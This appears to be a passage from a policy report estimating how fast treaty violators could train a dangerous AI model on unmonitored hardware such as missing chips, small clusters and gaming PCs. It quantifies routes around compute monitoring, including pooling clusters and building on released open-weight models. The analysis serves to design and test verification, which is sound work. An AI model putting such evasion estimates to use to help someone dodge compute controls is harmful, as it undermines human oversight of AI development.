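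Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Epoch calculates that 100 days at this speed would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training run. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating the figure directly to AI training, because protein simulation is a very different workload. Each computer can work on its own piece for hours, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic, with almost no need to contact the others.

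Folding@home's number of participants is more useful here than its speed. At its peak, it had about 280,000 graphics processors, equal to 0.11 percent of the roughly 255 million gaming PCs and laptops now in use. That was for a legal project with obvious benefits, at a time when many people were stuck at home and wanted to help.

Templar, the network that produced Covenant-72B, rewards participants with cryptocurrency. Epoch estimates its effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is far above the 7 × 10^16 implied by Covenant-72B's own figures, and it exceeds even the 16-bit peak of 20 servers with eight B200s each (about 3.6 × 10^17). Epoch may have counted more hardware than contributed to the model. Those 20 servers equal about 360 H100e, or 0.12 percent of the middle estimate for the world's small clusters. Each server also slightly exceeds MIRI's limit.

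The third comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Mining machines can't train AI models, so only the amount of money is comparable. At MIRI's price, $30 billion would buy nearly a million H100s. Epoch suggests that this much could pay for a one-gigawatt data center capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run. Bitcoin shows how much investment a network can attract by paying its participants. But miners bought new machines for the purpose, while a consolidation agreement would send new AI chips to monitored facilities.

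A network could still pay owners to enroll their existing machines. It would have to cover at least the electricity, which for gaming cards comes to about $3,900 a year per H100e at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running a tenth of the world's gaming hardware around the clock would cost about $4.3 billion a year before any owner made a profit. A government or a very rich company could afford this, but it would be harder to get millions of people to accept money to take part in something illegal.

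A state could order people to take part, but only on its own territory. It could probably get a large share of the chips in its universities and companies, since it funds or regulates most of those institutions. Reaching households would be harder. If a country had a fifth of the world's gaming machines and its government got half of them to run for half the day, the enrollment share would be 5 percent.

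It is hard to see why a government would order households to contribute their gaming PCs. If it were willing to break the treaty openly, it could take over the monitored data centers in its territory, which have fast links and far more computing power. Gaming PCs would appeal only to a government that wanted to hide its violation, and it could not hide an order sent to tens of millions of households.

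### Is the total a ceiling or a distraction?

Some researchers think the total computing power in scattered hands hardly matters, because nobody could assemble it unnoticed. Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes several of them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, call fears about decentralized training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so governments have few companies to watch. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, considers frontier training on home computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

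Others treat the total as an upper limit that a single training run could get closer to as methods improve. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects centralized training to stay ahead but thinks papers like the one on DiLoCoX are substantially closing the gap. *Unextractable Protocol Models* suggests that decentralized training may be further along than many researchers realize. MIRI's April 2026 amendment was a response to the same possibility.

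The two sides are mostly discussing different discounts. On pooling efficiency, which better methods raise, the optimists have the stronger evidence. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and barely beat guessing on MMLU, but fifteen months later Covenant-72B matched a respectable centrally trained model. Erdil's objection to slow links is now somewhat weaker, at least for servers, but it still holds for most home computers, which would have to split a large model between them.

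Better methods do much less to increase enrollment, because they might let owners of weaker machines join but don't give them a reason to. Epoch AI similarly concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

Heim and Pilz's argument needs adjusting for a treaty. The companies on their short list would have their chips in monitored facilities, and the chips left outside would belong to everyone else. Small clusters and gaming cards would be hard to bring together because they have many thousands or millions of owners. Missing chips could be easier, because one government or company might already control a large share of them and so not need to recruit other owners.

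### Values for the two discounts

Each type of hardware needs its own values because the types differ so much. For missing chips, pooling efficiency could be 1 if they are all in one data center. The middle value of 0.6 assumes about eight sites, with Epoch's 1.5-fold loss and a little waiting. The low value assumes the chips are as scattered as small clusters. The enrollment share for missing chips is a guess about who owns them. It would be 90 percent if one government held nearly all of them, and 10 percent if they were spread among many smugglers' customers.

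For small clusters and the older accelerators that owners could keep under MIRI's limit, the middle pooling efficiency is the 0.2 derived from Covenant-72B. The low value of 0.05 combines that run's other losses with Epoch's 6-fold penalty. The high value is based on the assumption that training with many copies carries almost no penalty for large models. Enrollment ranges from 0.1 percent, roughly what Templar achieved, to 20 percent for a state that commands every cluster it can reach. The middle value is 1 percent, for a well-funded network that pays its participants.

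Gaming machines would have to split the model, with each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model spread across 200 small cards. If 255,000 machines took part, about as many as in Folding@home, they would hold about 1,300 copies. Epoch's curve gives a 4-fold penalty for that many copies, and the 20 percent overhead from splitting brings efficiency down to 0.2. This is the high value, because it ignores slow home connections and machines that drop out mid-step. The middle value of 0.05 allows another factor of four for those problems. That is well below the efficiency of 0.2 to 0.4 that Plan A's estimate of 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices seems to require.

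| Hardware outside at the end of 2026 (middle case) | Pooling efficiency: low / middle / high | Enrollment share: low / middle / high | Usable in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chips, 750,000 H100e | 0.2 / 0.6 / 1 | 10% / 50% / 90% | 225,000 H100e |
| Small clusters and older accelerators, 374,000 H100e | 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1% / 1% / 20% | 750 H100e |
| Gaming cards and laptops, 11 million H100e | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.2 | 0.01% / 0.1% / 5% | 550 H100e |

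None of the runs described above used phones or consoles, and their efficiency is probably close enough to zero to leave them out.

Gaming hardware makes up about 90 percent of the computing power in this table but well under 1 percent of what one run could use in the middle case. Missing chips make up nearly all of the usable computing power. Even with the high values for both discounts, gaming hardware would contribute 110,000 H100e, about half as much as missing chips do with their middle values. The figure of 225,000 depends heavily on the guess that one organizer controls half the missing chips. The figure would fall to 45,000 if that share were 10 percent.

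## How much compute a dangerous model would need

Target compute, the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model, is the least settled input in the formula. The figures for chips and gaming cards describe existing hardware, but serious estimates of target compute range from 10^24 FLOP to more than 10^27, partly because the people who propose them are considering different dangers.

### What "dangerous" could mean

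A model could be dangerous because it helps people make weapons. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, AI companies have begun to say that they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. By that standard, training a dangerous model may take no more compute than some existing models took.

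A model that could do AI research on its own would also be dangerous because it could find more efficient training methods. If many people had copies, inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on such research. OpenAI says it plans to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In one sign of progress toward that, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, though people were still directing that work.

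MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, and it says nobody knows how many FLOP that would take. Scaling laws predict how a model's error in guessing the next word falls as training compute grows, but no one knows what level of error corresponds to the ability to design a weapon or run a laboratory. These predictions also depend on training methods and data staying the same, and both are improving quickly.

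### The candidates

MIRI's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI estimates would cost around a million dollars. This threshold is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two capable models that anyone can download.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has urged governments to adopt the same threshold for high-risk models. It argues that such models need far more compute than others, so a threshold can single out a small number of them. GPT-4 exceeded this threshold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at about 1.6 × 10^25.

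California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. An earlier US executive order used the same threshold for its reporting rules.

These laws require developers who train above their thresholds to do things like test their models and report on safety, but none of them bans the training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute thresholds as one of the best available ways to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. Such a threshold works well if it catches most models worth a closer look, even if nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are therefore weak evidence about how much compute a dangerous model needs.

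The largest training run so far is a more natural reference point for anyone who thinks that existing models are safe enough. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies rarely publish these numbers now, so larger runs may well be missing from the list. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the largest run used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is one forum writer's estimate, but it is plausible, because at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch finds for frontier models, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

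| Target (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Models near it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's ban | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25), GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Grok 4 is five times larger |
| 5 × 10^26 | Largest run on Epoch's list | Grok 4 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | Forum estimate of the largest run | Probably Mythos 5 |

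### Is 10^24 too low?

Some readers of MIRI's draft treaty object that its limits are far too strict. Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the draft allows, and it didn't cause a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s, the most that one owner could keep unmonitored, would need about 1,000 years to repeat that run at 8-bit speed. If training methods became ten times as efficient, the chips would still need 100 years. On this view, the treaty could allow clusters several times larger and still keep today's frontier models out of reach for decades.

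MIRI agrees that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense when it wrote its draft agreement, but argues that the same amount of compute trains a more capable model each year. It expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after the draft. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the draft would train as capable a model as 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the draft. If they improve tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10^26 FLOP. MIRI also thinks the frontier may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. Because no one knows how close, it wants the limit to leave a margin below the frontier.

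Both arguments depend on the rate of progress. A run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4 after 5.7 years if progress is threefold a year, or after 2.7 years, in early 2028, if it is tenfold. The critics are right about the past, but their margin could be gone before a treaty signed in 2029 took effect.

But if Grok 4 was harmless, matching it would not itself be a disaster. A violator would have to get well past it to build a dangerous model, and MIRI admits that it doesn't know how far. MIRI also notes that setting the limit too low would deprive the world of useful AI. The 10^24 limit makes sense as a cautious rule, but nobody has shown that a model trained with that much compute would be dangerous.

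### How fast training methods improve

In the best-known measurement, Ho and colleagues (2024) analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. MIRI's draft relies on this figure, which covers only pretraining. With updated data, the figure's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

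Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the method treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If more skilled developers tend to choose larger or smaller training runs, the estimate will mix the effect of skill with that of compute. The true rate could then be much faster or much slower than threefold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed newer components one at a time from a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. A modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, although multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times.

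Most of the historical efficiency gain depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that took more compute to reach. By extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. At a tiny budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The extrapolation to 2023 budgets is long, since the researchers' largest models had only about 29 million parameters.

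A treaty violator with little compute might gain less from new methods than frontier companies do, because some methods help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method whose benefit grows from a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP to a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. A violator limited to 10^24 FLOP would get most of the benefit of that method, but might gain little from one that only starts to help at 10^26 FLOP.

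Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran another set of small experiments, with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. They combined the best-known public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the two. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and text written by other models, so they probably understate recent progress.

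Studies that look at benchmark scores find much faster improvement. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach a given score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. Another problem is that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Yet the critic also predicted that the compute needed to match one 2025 DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

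This approach can produce absurd results when applied to a single pair of models. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which works out to a 240-million-fold improvement per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes this example as a warning. Its own direct comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and its main statistical method gives about sixfold.

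In February 2026, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, raised his estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He now guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. He doubts that new algorithms alone could explain this. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, and some from methods that work better at larger scale.

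The last column of the table applies each rate to Grok 4 and gives the compute that would match it in December 2026, 17 months after its release:

| Estimate | Method | Fall per year | Range | FLOP to match Grok 4 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | | 1.7 × 10^26 |
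| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistics, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistics on benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Ho's 2026 guess | Judgment, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Scher, median | Smallest run for each score | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

Scher's distinction between catching up and advancing the frontier helps explain the spread. Someone who wants to match an existing model can train on that model's answers, a technique called distillation, and already knows that the goal is achievable. Ho mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, but a violator wouldn't need to repeat that training if the larger model was already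 public.

The fast estimates in the table are therefore the right ones for a violator trying to reproduce something like Grok 4. They are too optimistic for a violator trying to build something that nobody has built before, who would have no better model to learn from. A rate of two- to sixfold a year seems more reasonable in that case.

### Why falling prices are a different measure

In September 2026, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, described a seemingly faster decline. It found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

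This is the cost of using a model, which can fall even if training one takes as much compute as before. Cheaper chips and competition between companies both reduce it. Developers can also train a small model on far more text than would be efficient for its size, which makes training more expensive but every answer cheaper. Patel and Han say that, partly for this reason, frontier models now train on up to 100 times as much data as the most compute-efficient method would use.

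*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell somewhat more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes their estimate that only about threefold a year remains after removing the effects of hardware prices and competition. Even that figure measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them. Using the 13-fold figure to reduce target compute would count cheaper hardware as better training methods, although the formula already has a separate input for the number of chips outside the agreement.

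### Starting from a released model

A violator could start from an existing model. Many developers publish their models' weights, the trained values of all the parameters, and anyone with a copy can train the model further. The original developer has already done the pretraining, so target compute includes only the compute the violator adds.

DeepSeek's models give a rough idea of how much that might be. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek then trained it further to produce R1, which reasons at length before it answers. MIRI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which leaves roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the further training. This is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still,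 it suggests that DeepSeek turned an ordinary language model into a strong reasoning model with about a fifth of the compute used for pretraining.

The gain from that kind of training can be large. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with a tenfold increase in training compute. OpenAI used less total compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused more on the later stages of training a smaller model.

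MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training is about a seventh of what DeepSeek's R1 seems to have needed, so it would have prohibited that run. The cap would still allow smaller improvements to models that are already strong.

How much further training a dangerous model would need depends on how good open-weight models are when the treaty takes effect. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the best closed models. If a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold and developers keep publishing weights, an open-weight model could cross it within a year. Reaching that capability would then take almost no further training compute, and a limit on training would come too late.

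The savings are less certain for superintelligence. Further training works partly by drawing out abilities the model picked up in pretraining, and nobody knows how far a violator could push a 2026 model this way. A violator might need a much larger base model.

### Compute for running the model

A violator would also need hardware to run the model once it is trained. The amount depends on how many copies the violator needs and how long each one reasons. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that running a model takes much less hardware than training it.

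Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^13 FLOP/s. If an H100 achieves 10 percent of its 8-bit peak at this work, it can run roughly 20 copies at once. This is in line with another Epoch estimate, which Stewart (2026) summarizes in *The Epoch Brief*, that the world could soon run at most about 2 billion AI agents, assuming they use cheap models. Spread over 50 million H100e, that is about 40 agents for each.

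One copy of the model writing nonstop for a year would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes as many operations as running about 300,000 copies for a year. Someone who wanted advice on making a weapon would need only a few copies, so running them would take negligible compute.

Automated research would take more compute. Ten thousand copies working for a year would use about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the size of the largest training run MIRI would allow, and they would also need chips for their experiments. Reasoning models get some of their ability from longer answers instead of larger training runs. If each copy had to write ten times as much text to solve a problem, the total would be ten times as large.

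Hardware outside the agreement is better suited to running models than to training them, because separate copies don't have to exchange updates. In the middle case, one organizer controls 375,000 H100e of missing chips, which could run more than 7 million copies. A shortage of compute would therefore limit that organizer's training long before it limited its use of the trained model. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because controls on running models would have to be much more invasive.

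### Three targets for the calculation

No single target suits every definition of danger, so the calculation of training time needs three.

The low target is 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins. This is somewhat more than DeepSeek seems to have spent on turning V3 into R1, so it represents a violator who starts from a good public model and only needs to improve it. It is also about half the compute needed to train a new model that matches Grok 4, at the fast end of Ho's range.

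The middle target is 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, training a model from scratch to match Grok 4 would take about that much compute at the end of 2026. If progress is tenfold a year, it would take a fifth of that, so a model trained with the full 10^26 FLOP would be well beyond Grok 4. This is the most sensible single target for someone who thinks that danger begins somewhat above the models of 2025.

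The high target is 10^27 FLOP, close to the forum estimate for the largest run so far. It represents a violator who has to use as much compute as the biggest companies, with methods no better than theirs. A dangerous model could need more. The same forum post expects a frontier model in 2028 to take 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and superintelligence could need even more. A target of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take 20 times as long to reach as the high target, and the EU's 10^25 FLOP would take a tenth as long as the middle one.

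## Calculating the training time

In the simplest case, an owner works alone with one cluster that is within the size limit, but breaks the ban on large training runs. The owner doesn't have to recruit other owners or pool chips with them, so the training time depends only on the compute target, the chips and their utilization.

### One cluster at the limit

Sixteen H100s at 8-bit speed and 50 percent utilization perform

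16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, which is the figure Scher and colleagues give. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years, and one the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) takes about 1,000 years.

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader calculated that the same run would take 1,981 years. The reader also assumed 50 percent utilization but put an H100's speed at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is roughly its 16-bit speed. Someone on MIRI's side replied, suggesting the 8-bit speed instead.

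The difference also affects the looser limit the reader proposed, which was meant to ensure that a run like Grok 4 would be 50 years away even with methods ten times as efficient. That limit allows clusters of 64 H100s at 16-bit speed, but only 32 at 8-bit speed.

Memory is a further obstacle. Sixteen H100s have room to train about 80 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

### Many clusters together

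Now suppose that violators pool 150,000 H100e, half the middle estimate for the world's small clusters at the end of 2026. In sets of 16, that is 9,375 clusters, close to the 10,000 for which Epoch AI extrapolates a sixfold loss. Epoch assumes 30 percent utilization when it estimates the 8-bit training speed of a large Microsoft data center in Atlanta, and the same figure is reasonable here. The usable speed is

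150,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 / 6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

If every cluster took part, the group would reach 10^24 FLOP in 19 hours and 5 × 10^26 in about 13 months. If a tenth took part, the larger run would take almost 11 years.

That last figure is a little too pessimistic, because a run on a tenth as many clusters would not suffer the full sixfold loss. Under Epoch's extrapolation, a run on about 940 clusters would lose a factor of 3.8 and take just under seven years. By the same extrapolation, ten times as many clusters would train only 6.4 times as fast.

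A network training at Folding@home's peak speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s would need about five days for 10^24 FLOP and 6.5 years for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming slow links caused no loss. At a pooling efficiency of 5 percent, the middle value for gaming machines, the longer run would take 130 years.

The network that trained Covenant-72B is a better guide to what people have achieved so far. It ran at about 7 × 10^16 useful FLOP/s. At that rate, it would take five and a half months to perform 10^24 FLOP and 45 years to perform 10^26.

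### The longest useful run

Starting an 11-year training run makes no sense if better methods will soon make a shorter one possible. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can be before it makes sense to wait.

They imagine a developer with a fixed deadline who can choose when to start. In the simplest version, the run keeps the same chips, methods and budget throughout. Starting a day later costs a day of training, which is a small share of a long run and a large share of a short one. It also lets the developer begin with slightly better means. Waiting pays as long as the gain in speed is larger than the share of running time lost. The two are equal when the run lasts

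T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of computing power per dollar, software (the efficiency of training methods) and spending. Each is a continuous yearly rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity grows in a year, so threefold growth is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. The rates add because the quantities multiply.

If the combined means grow as e^(gS) with the starting date S, a run that ends at a deadline D accumulates training in proportion to e^(gS) × (D − S). The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(D − S) − 1], which is zero when D − S = 1/g.

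Sevilla and colleagues got 0.54 years, or 6.5 months, using rates of 0.281 for hardware, 0.541 for software and 1.03 for spending. The hardware rate alone would give 3.6 years. Their software rate came from research on image recognition, and they thought it was probably too low for language models.

Epoch AI later updated the calculation, using yearly progress of threefold in methods and 1.35-fold in hardware. It got a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It left out spending because developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch expected them to reach the limit around May 2027.

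Spending still matters for a developer who can't add chips midway. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Adding those rates brings T down to between four and five months:

| Conditions | Methods, per year | Hardware, per year | Spending, per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 6.5 months |
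| Epoch's update, without spending | 3-fold | 1.35-fold | not counted | 8.6 months |
| Epoch's update, with recent spending growth | 3-fold | 1.35-fold | 3- to 4-fold | 4.3 to 4.8 months |
| An agreement that slows all three | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 2.2 years |

The last row is illustrative, since nobody knows how well a treaty would slow research. It shows roughly what to expect if research restrictions mostly worked and a violator could buy few new chips. If all three stopped improving, there would be no reason to wait, and T would have no upper limit. Chip failures and the risk of discovery would then determine how long a run could last.

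Sevilla and colleagues argue for T partly because developers who train for too long will fall behind competitors who started later. That argument does not carry over to a treaty, because a violator might have no competitors. But the same T applies to someone who just wants to reach a given target as soon as possible.

For the 11-year run, suppose the violator's hardware stays the same and methods improve threefold a year, so that T is 1/1.10 years, or 11 months. If the violator waits 2.2 years, methods will be almost 12 times as efficient, and the run will take 11 months. It will finish 3.2 years from now instead of almost 11. A training time longer than T is therefore a reason for the violator to wait, but it doesn't rule out training the model.

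### Results for the middle estimates

The model case assumed that at least 10 percent of the clusters would take part, far above the middle estimate of 1 percent. Using the middle estimates for the end of 2026 requires a separate calculation for each type of hardware.

For missing chips, the stock is 750,000 H100e, pooling efficiency is 0.6 and one organizer controls half of them. At 8-bit speed and 30 percent utilization, this gives

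750,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Small clusters have 300,000 H100e, and older accelerators that owners could keep under MIRI's limit have 74,000. Pooling efficiency is 0.2 and the enrollment share is 1 percent for both. The older chips can't train in 8 bits, so they count at the H100's 16-bit speed, 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s:

(300,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 + 74,000 × 0.99 × 10^15) × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 4.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

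Gaming cards and laptops have 11 million H100e, with a pooling efficiency of 0.05 and an enrollment share of 0.1 percent. Many of them also lack an 8-bit training mode, so the 16-bit speed is the safer choice for all of them:

11,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The training times in the table are the three targets divided by these speeds. "Too long" means longer than 2.2 years, the longest useful run under the slower progress assumed above. Times without a note are below four months, so they would be practical even at recent rates of progress.

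| Hardware | Usable H100e | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 16 H100s (50 percent utilization) | 16 | 2.0 years (only if progress slows) | 200 years (too long) | 2,000 years (too long) |
| Gaming cards and laptops | 550 | 71 days | 19 years (too long) | 190 years (too long) |
| Small clusters and older accelerators | 750 | 29 days | 7.9 years (too long) | 79 years (too long) |
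| Gaming hardware, small clusters and older accelerators together | 1,300 | 21 days | 5.6 years (too long) | 56 years (too long) |
| Missing chips | 225,000 | 2 hours | 9 days | 87 days |

Missing chips are the only hardware in the table that could practically reach 10^26 FLOP. Adding all the other hardware would shorten the training time by less than 1 percent. The two-hour figure is only arithmetic and leaves out preparing the data and getting the machines to work together, which would take far longer than two hours.

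A training run on the hardware that owners could lawfully keep would reach 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, within a few weeks. In the middle case, the run would use small clusters and older accelerators amounting to about 3,700 H100e, or at least 230 clusters of the maximum size. The limit of 16 H100e per cluster therefore prevents runs of 10^24 FLOP only as long as very few owners are willing to break the rule against pooling. It is much more effective at preventing runs that reach the higher targets.

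The estimated training time for small clusters may be somewhat too short. It assumes a pooling efficiency of 0.2, which comes from a run with about 20 sites, and Epoch's extrapolation implies more waste with 230. Training with 10^26 FLOP would then take about 1.6 times as long, or closer to 12 years than eight.

### How seriously to take the missing chips

The result for missing chips assumes that the search misses a very large number of them. One organizer would control 375,000 H100e, which would draw about 0.4 gigawatts at the efficiency of a modern Blackwell site. The pooling efficiency assumes eight sites, so each would hold about 47,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000. If they are right, the middle case is too pessimistic about governments' ability to find hidden chips.

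Training could still be practical if one organizer had only a tenth of the missing chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 43 days, which would be practical at recent rates of progress. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 14 months, which would be practical only if progress slowed.

It is also possible to run the calculation backwards and ask how many missing chips a treaty could tolerate. For 10^26 FLOP to take at least a year, an organizer must have no more than about 5,300 usable H100e:

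10^26 / (3.16 × 10^7 seconds × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 5,300.

With a pooling efficiency of 0.6 and an enrollment share of one half, that corresponds to about 18,000 missing H100e worldwide. Governments could miss only 0.04 percent of the 50 million in existence, while Plan A expects them to miss 1.5 percent. For a training run of 10^27 FLOP to take a year, they could miss about 0.36 percent.

### Which target matters

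Which standard to use depends on the target, and a recent disclosure makes 10^26 FLOP look more relevant. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on the training of Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

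In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A, for instance, would make new training methods public on the assumption that all clusters large enough to exploit them are monitored. If less compute is enough to train a dangerous model, smaller unmonitored stocks become dangerous sooner.

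However, a reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that took more compute. Its guess is that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since have roughly tripled efficiency. If so, matching that model would take about 10^26 FLOP today.

Other companies still use more computation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The high target therefore still describes the largest runs fairly well, but a violator with Anthropic's methods could apparently build a model near the 2026 frontier with a tenth as much computation. A violator without those methods, which Anthropic has not published in full, would need more.

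### How uncertain the times are

Each input has a low, middle and high value. The table shows each input's high value divided by its low value, and its percentage share of the total uncertainty in the usable speed. The shares are based on the square of each range's width on a logarithmic scale, which makes the inputs' effects easiest to compare because doubling and halving a number are steps of equal size. Utilization ranges from 20 to 50 percent for every type of hardware.

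| Input | Missing chips | Small clusters and older accelerators | Gaming cards and laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of hardware | 16-fold (48%) | 30-fold (25%) | 3.4-fold (3%) |
| Utilization | 2.5-fold (5%) | 2.5-fold (2%) | 2.5-fold (2%) |
| Pooling efficiency | 5-fold (16%) | 10-fold (12%) | 20-fold (18%) |
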